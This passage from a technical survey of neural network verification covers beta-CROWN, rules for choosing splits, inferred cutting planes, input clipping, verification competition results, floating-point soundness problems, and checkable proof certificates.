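to the objective, so the bound falls without limit as β grows, and the verifier discards the case once the bound reaches zero. CROWN without β cannot recognise such cases, which is why *Beta-CROWN* calls its combination with branch and bound incomplete unless a linear-programming solver checks for them.

For fixed slopes α and hidden-unit bounds, the bound is convex in β. The optimiser updates α and β together by gradient steps and sets any negative β to zero. With the best α and β, the bound equals the optimum of the case's linear program with the same hidden-unit bounds. Optimising the hidden-unit bounds as well can give a tighter bound than this linear program, but each hidden unit's bound then needs its own set of α and β variables, about L²d² in total for L layers of d units. Sharing one set among the units of a layer reduces the total to about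 L²d.

Results on the "deep" CIFAR-10 network of the oval20 benchmark show the benefit of the β multipliers. An LP-based verifier averaged 401 cases and 2,751 seconds per property, and 39% of its runs reached the one-hour limit. *Fast and Complete*, which uses bound propagation without β, averaged 2,455 cases and 106 seconds. β-CROWN averaged 205 cases and 6 seconds with the same splitting rule as the LP-based verifier. The times for the two older methods were reported by their developers, so part of the difference may be due to hardware.

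Stopping the search early also gives a strong incomplete method. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN alone verified 15.8% of the images and β-CROWN verified 72.7%, where attacks put the upper limit at 73.2%. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from the earlier comparison with PRIMA, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of the images, while the eigenvalue method of Dathathri and colleagues verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

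### Choosing a unit to split

The order of the splits does not affect completeness, but it can greatly change the number of cases. The ideal rule would try every unstable unit, bound both resulting cases, and choose the unit that tightens the bounds most. With thousands of unstable units, trying them all takes too long.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, instead estimates the improvement from quantities that the backward pass has already computed. One is the offset −lν, which an unstable unit with a positive coefficient adds to the bound and which splitting the unit removes. In the running example each offset is 1, which suggests that splitting z₁ would lower the bound from 3 to 2. The bound does fall to 2 in the off case, but in the on case the slope of z₁ also rises from 1/2 to 1, which brings the bound back to 3.

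Filtered smart branching, the rule of De Palma and colleagues, corrects such mistakes by using a quick estimate only to shortlist units. It then computes fast dual bounds for the shortlisted units and splits the one that improves the bound most. With β-CROWN on the base network of oval20, this rule needed 59% fewer cases than BaBSR and about half the time. On the deep network, it cut the number of cases from 205 to 41. Lu and Kumar (2020) trained a graph neural network to choose the unit, and De Palma and colleagues report competitive results without the long training.

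A verifier can also split the input set, for instance by halving the range of one coordinate. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For convolutional networks with around a thousand hidden units, splitting the units works better, according to earlier experiments that De Palma and colleagues cite.

### Inequalities from solved cases

BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024), turns a solved case into an inequality that helps solve the others. Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of a case after discarding it.

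Let σ be the switch of a unit, 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose the verifier has solved a case in which the units in a set A are on and those in a set B are off. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one unit, so

Σ σ over A + Σ (1 − σ) over B ≤ |A| + |B| − 1.

In the running example, the solved case "z₁ on, z₂ off" gives σ₁ + (1 − σ₂) ≤ 1. BICCOS then tries to strengthen the inequality by dropping splits that are unnecessary for the proof. Here z₂ off is enough, because y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 whatever the state of z₁. The inequality becomes σ₂ ≥ 1, which rules out two of the four on/off patterns instead of one.

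The verifier adds these inequalities to the backward pass using GCP-CROWN's multipliers. Unlike the cutting planes described earlier, these inequalities exclude some real runs of the network, but they are safe to use because the verifier has already proved the excluded inputs harmless. SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, similarly record constraints that rule out choices already shown to fail. The verifier NeuralSAT applies this technique to neural networks.

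### Clipping the input set

Splits also narrow the ranges of the other hidden units, but most verifiers make little use of this because recomputing every hidden-unit bound in every case takes too long. Instead, they keep the hidden-unit bounds from the start of the search and optimise only the final bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to update the hidden-unit bounds with less computation.

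Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Given a constraint aᵀx + c ≤ 0 and a coordinate with aᵢ > 0, it sets the other coordinates to the values that make their terms smallest and solves for the largest xᵢ the constraint allows. If aᵢ < 0, the same calculation raises the lower bound on xᵢ. One pass over the coordinates gives the smallest box that contains all the permitted inputs. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden units on the new box. On a network with about 6,200 hidden units, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for new backward passes.

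The constraint can be a split, as in the modified example above. In that example, the split x₁ + x₂ + 1/2 ≤ 0 shrinks the square to [−1, 1/2]² and narrows the interval for z₂ from [−2, 2] to [−1.5, 1.5]. The bound on y falls to 1.5, which is exact and tighter than the 1.75 from β alone.

The constraint can also come from the output bound. In the original running example, the first backward pass gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which already proves the requirement wherever x₁ ≤ 1/2. Only inputs with x₁ ≥ 1/2 remain, and on that smaller box both pre-activations lie in [−1/2, 2]. The upper lines become 0.8z + 0.4, so

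y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

The requirement now holds everywhere, without a single split.

A box cannot represent every constraint, though. The split x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 leaves the square unchanged, because each coordinate can still reach both of its ends. Complete clipping therefore keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten each hidden unit directly. For a unit with pre-activation x₁ + 2x₂ it gives

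x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ |1 − β| + |2 − β| for every β ≥ 0,

which lowers the upper bound from 3 to 1 at β = 1. This is the dual of the small linear problem in the first section, with −β in place of λ. For n inputs, the function of β is piecewise linear with at most n kinks, so sorting them gives the exact minimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even with a limit of ten simplex steps.

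Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96% on some benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping more than halved both the problem size and the total running time for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller brings a system back to a stable state.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The annual competition shows what these methods can do together. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. The 2026 track was larger, with 24 benchmarks instead of 16 and 3,373 instances, so the counts from the two years are not directly comparable. The leading tools in 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report, were:

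| Tool | Main methods | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bound propagation, branch and bound, cutting planes | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation with tunable slopes, zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with relaxed bounds, linear programs | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |

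The backward passes of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck compute dual bounds in the sense used in earlier sections. PyRAT mainly tracks sets of reachable values instead. Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops. It solved 46% of the instances but proved only 544, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. The benchmarks varied widely:

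| Benchmark | Network type | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN solved | SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 76.2% |
| Malware classification | convolutional | 0.1–1.5 million | 4,000 | 100% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
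| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Vision transformers | attention layers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 0% |

A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its 18 instances change only a single pixel. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes logical formulas with up to 100 variables, the kind of construction used in the hardness proofs.

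α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and 190 of them came from five image-classification benchmarks. These shares say little about ordinary images, because the organisers of several benchmarks picked hard instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet they removed everything that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple's successes there were all counterexamples. For the transformers they also removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, where α,β-CROWN managed 123, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. On a traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks restrict most weights to ±1, no tool proved a single property.

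In a less selective test, run during the preparation of a new benchmark on certified training, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to verify six robustly trained convolutional networks on 10,000 test images each. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. The rate was 1.3% for both CIFAR-10 networks trained for pixel changes of 8/255. For changes of 2/255, it was 6.6% on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider one, although the wider network was more accurate on unmodified images.

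## Rounding errors and checkable certificates

Weak duality is a theorem about real numbers, but verifiers and deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of significant digits. A verifier can therefore report a false property as proved, even though the theorem is correct.

### Where rounding enters

Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so rounding errors come from multiplying and adding the stored weights, not from the weights themselves. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so one operation can be off by about 6 parts in 100 million. For a sum of 1,000 products, each of size about 1, the standard worst-case limit on the total error is about 0.06 in single precision and 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. The actual error is usually far smaller, because many of the individual rounding errors cancel.

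Rounding errors can change the verdict only when the bound is close to zero. If the error is at most 0.001, a computed bound of −0.086 on v* is safe, but when the computed bound is −0.0001, the true bound may be +0.0009. Bounds often end up this close to zero because verifiers stop working on a case as soon as its bound reaches zero. Branch and bound compares a bound with zero for every case, and a single wrong decision can discard the only case that contains a counterexample.

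Rounding can also make the relaxation invalid. For an unstable unit with the interval [−1, 2], the upper line is (2/3)z + 2/3. A program that rounds both numbers down to 0.666 gets a line that reaches only 1.998 at z = 2, where the ReLU is 2. Recomputing the offset for the rounded slope avoids this error. With ν̂ = 1 and ν = 0.666, the formula from the Lagrangian dual gives max(0.666, 0, 0.668) = 0.668, and the line 0.666z + 0.668 stays at or above the ReLU on the whole interval.

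Outward rounding deals with the remaining errors by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down at every operation, so the computed upper bound is never below the exact one. With three significant digits, 2/3 becomes 0.667 in an upper bound and 0.666 in a lower bound. Each step makes the bounds slightly looser, and over a whole network they can become much looser. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding. In single precision, it certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers.

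### The deployed network

Outward rounding in the verifier gives a bound that holds for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires a bound on the outputs that the deployed network actually computes, which depend on the order of operations. When each result is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

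Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding also bounds the deployed network's output if it uses the same precision and order of operations as the network. Without that match, the bounds may miss the output, and none of the verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, was practically sound. Other researchers have shown verifiers certifying false properties because of rounding, including Jia and Rinard (2020) in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

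A safety margin can account for rounding errors. If rounding changes cᵀf(x) + d by at most E at every input in X, a dual bound of −E or less also proves the requirement for the deployed network. In the running example, the quadratic bound of about 2.414 on y allows an E of 0.085.

Murray derives such a margin for verifiers based on Lipschitz bounds. The method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the real-number outputs anywhere in the input ball. It also rules out overflow, where the usual error formulas fail. The check takes milliseconds per input, and one experiment covered a test set of 500,000 examples. The extra margin reduced verified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a high-precision run of the network recovered most of the loss.

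A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. The best, CBMC, reached at most 375 correct verdicts and, in the same run, reported 69 nonexistent violations. Only PeSCo declared unsafe programs safe, in 10 to 27 tasks depending on how it modelled the mathematical library. Most of the other runs ended without a verdict.

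### Wrong verdicts in practice

The annual competition's 150-point penalty for a wrong answer works only if someone can show that the answer is wrong. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a test that does not depend on other tools. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these instances must contain an error.

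With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting hidden units, "proved" all ten planted instances on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values by its mean. Both tools used a library that assumed neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since corrected it.
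- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" all ten instances on a tanh network and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, and no tool gave any on the 16 fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which contain 137 of the counterexamples. This is only weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier that runs out of time also gives no false proofs, and the tools rarely found the counterexamples on these networks. The pooling error was an ordinary programming mistake that outward rounding would not have prevented. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included SoundnessBench among its benchmarks.

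Refutations also have a rounding problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only within a fixed tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to the limit may still change status depending on the details of the computation.

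### Multipliers as certificates

A certificate is evidence that lets someone else check a result without trusting the program that found it. Dual multipliers make good certificates because bad ones only loosen the bound. Finding good multipliers may take thousands of gradient steps on a GPU, with rounding errors in each, but checking them takes one evaluation of the dual function, using exact fractions or outward rounding.

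The running example shows how little precision the multipliers need. The best quadratic bound, 1 + √2, uses irrational multipliers: about 0.707 on each unit's equality, 0.854 on x₁² ≤ 1 and 0.354 on x₂² ≤ 1. Replace them by 0.7, 0.84 and 0.35. In exact arithmetic, the relaxed output becomes

1.19 + 60/49

− 0.84 · (x₁ − (5/12)(t₁ + t₂))²

− (49/240) · (t₁ + t₂ − 120/49)²

− 0.35 · (t₁ − t₂ − x₂)².

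The squares can only lower the value, so y ≤ 1.19 + 60/49 = 11,831/4,900 ≈ 2.414. This bound is about 0.0003 above the best quadratic bound and well below 2.5. Anyone can check the proof by expanding the squares.

Careless rounding can still make a certificate useless. Rounding each multiplier to the nearest hundredth gives 0.71, 0.85 and 0.35. The multiplier on x₂² ≤ 1 is now 0.35, but it must be at least half of 0.71, or 0.355, so the matrix condition fails and the bound is infinite. Raising this multiplier to 0.355 gives a finite bound of about 2.414. The eigenvalue method of Dathathri and colleagues makes the same kind of repair automatically. The Lagrangian dual of the layer equations does not need this repair, because its multipliers can be any real numbers.

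This quadratic certificate uses no hidden-unit bounds, but most dual bounds do, and their certificates must prove those bounds too. The checker can recompute hidden-unit bounds that come from interval arithmetic, but each optimised dual bound needs its own multipliers. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, the final bound needs 200 multipliers in the decomposition dual. The second layer's 100 upper and 100 lower bounds need 100 multipliers each, which adds another 20,000.

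### Farkas certificates and proof trees

When a verifier splits a problem into cases, the certificate must contain a proof for each final case and show that the cases cover the whole input set. Verifiers that use linear programming usually prove a case by assuming that a counterexample exists and showing that the resulting constraints have no solution.

The Farkas lemma provides a short proof that a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues state it in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) for equations Av = 0 with an interval for each variable. These constraints have no solution exactly when there is a vector w for which the maximum of wᵀAv over the intervals is negative. Any solution would give wᵀAv = 0, which would exceed that maximum. The maximum is the support function of a box, so the entries of w are dual multipliers for the equations.

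In the running example, a counterexample has y ≥ 2.5. The hidden-unit bounds give t₁ ≤ 2 and t₂ ≤ 2, and three cases complete the proof:

| Final case | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ off | t₁ + t₂ − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z₁ on, z₂ off | t₁ + t₂ − y = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both on | 2x₁ − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The last equation is the sum of the network's five equations in that case, each with weight 1.

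*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The verifier records a tree with a split at each inner node and a Farkas vector at each leaf. A separate checker confirms that the root matches the original problem, that every split covers both states of a ReLU, and that every leaf's vector gives a contradiction. It also checks the bounds that Marabou learned from individual ReLUs. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is also at most 5. If numerical errors make a leaf's proof fail, a proof-producing logic solver could supply a replacement.

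The learned bounds make the proofs very large. Isac and colleagues trace which learned bounds each contradiction uses and delete the rest. They also remove a learned bound if the contradiction holds without it. Every leaf in the earlier table has a margin of 0.5, so a learned bound that had improved a total by only 0.3 would be unnecessary there. The table below gives averages per problem for five of their benchmarks, with proof size measured as the number of vectors.

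| Benchmark | Proof size, original | Proof size, reduced | Checking time, original | Checking time, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| MNIST robustness | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 0.96 s |

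Finding a proof for the MNIST network took 1,278 seconds, and checking it originally took longer. The reduction made verification 24% slower on this network but cut checking time by 84%. It also saves memory. Originally, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems ran out of memory at 16 GB. Deleting unused bounds during the search eliminated these failures and raised the number of completed proofs from 82 to 107.

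The networks in these tests are small by current standards; the MNIST network has 1,750 hidden units. Isac and colleagues included all the competition benchmarks that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, so it still cannot handle most of the larger networks that α,β-CROWN verifies.

### Exact arithmetic and verified checkers

Marabou's original checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. In December 2025, Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposed certificates made entirely of fractions. To prove that the inequalities Av ≤ b imply cᵀv ≤ τ, the certificate gives a vector of weights y, and the checker confirms that

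y ≥ 0, yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ.

The implication holds because cᵀv = yᵀAv ≤ yᵀb ≤ τ. By linear-programming duality, every true implication of this kind has such a certificate if A, b, c and τ are rational and some point satisfies Av ≤ b.

One of Gokavarapu's examples requires max(0, x₁ − 3/4) + max(0, x₂ − 3/4) to be at most 1/2 on the square [0, 1]². The upper edge of the triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU above by xᵢ/4. Adding these two bounds with weight 1 and the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 with weight 1/4 gives an upper bound of exactly 1/2 on the sum. The violation value is therefore 0, so outward rounding can easily lose the proof. A Farkas certificate that assumes a sum of at least 7/12 would exclude only violations of 1/12 or more.

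Gokavarapu also proves that an infeasible system in d variables always has a Farkas certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero weights, however many inequalities there are. But d includes the hidden variables, so it grows with the network. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check a certificate is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. Neither paper reports timings on trained networks.

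A checker that uses exact arithmetic can still have mistakes in its code. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that supports arithmetic of unlimited precision. In Imandra, they proved the direction of the Farkas lemma that the checker needs, namely that a valid vector rules out every solution. They also proved some properties of the code that handles splits and learned bounds, but had not yet proved the whole program correct. In their tests, the more reliable checker scaled less well.

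*TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean. It treats bounds from outside verifiers as untrusted and tests them with a small checker. Its own interval arithmetic has a formal soundness proof, but a Lean version of α,β-CROWN's full optimisation and search is still in progress. Murray verified the mathematics of the floating-point margin in Rocq, another proof assistant, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

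### Certificates for secret networks

The checkers described so far need the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, so a company can use one to show that its network passes a robustness or fairness check.

These proofs usually work in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Programs represent fractions there as scaled integers, which loses more precision than floating-point arithmetic. In September 2026, Das, Ng and colleagues reported in *Azkaban* that earlier work on zero-knowledge protocols had overlooked how this loss affects soundness. Such a protocol could prove that a program had run correctly even if the program's rounded bound was invalid.

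Azkaban instead performs interval arithmetic with sound rounding inside the finite field, using special methods for inner products and division. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks. It reduces total proof time by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier protocol for individual fairness (the requirement that similar people receive similar outcomes). Das and colleagues know of no earlier zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness.
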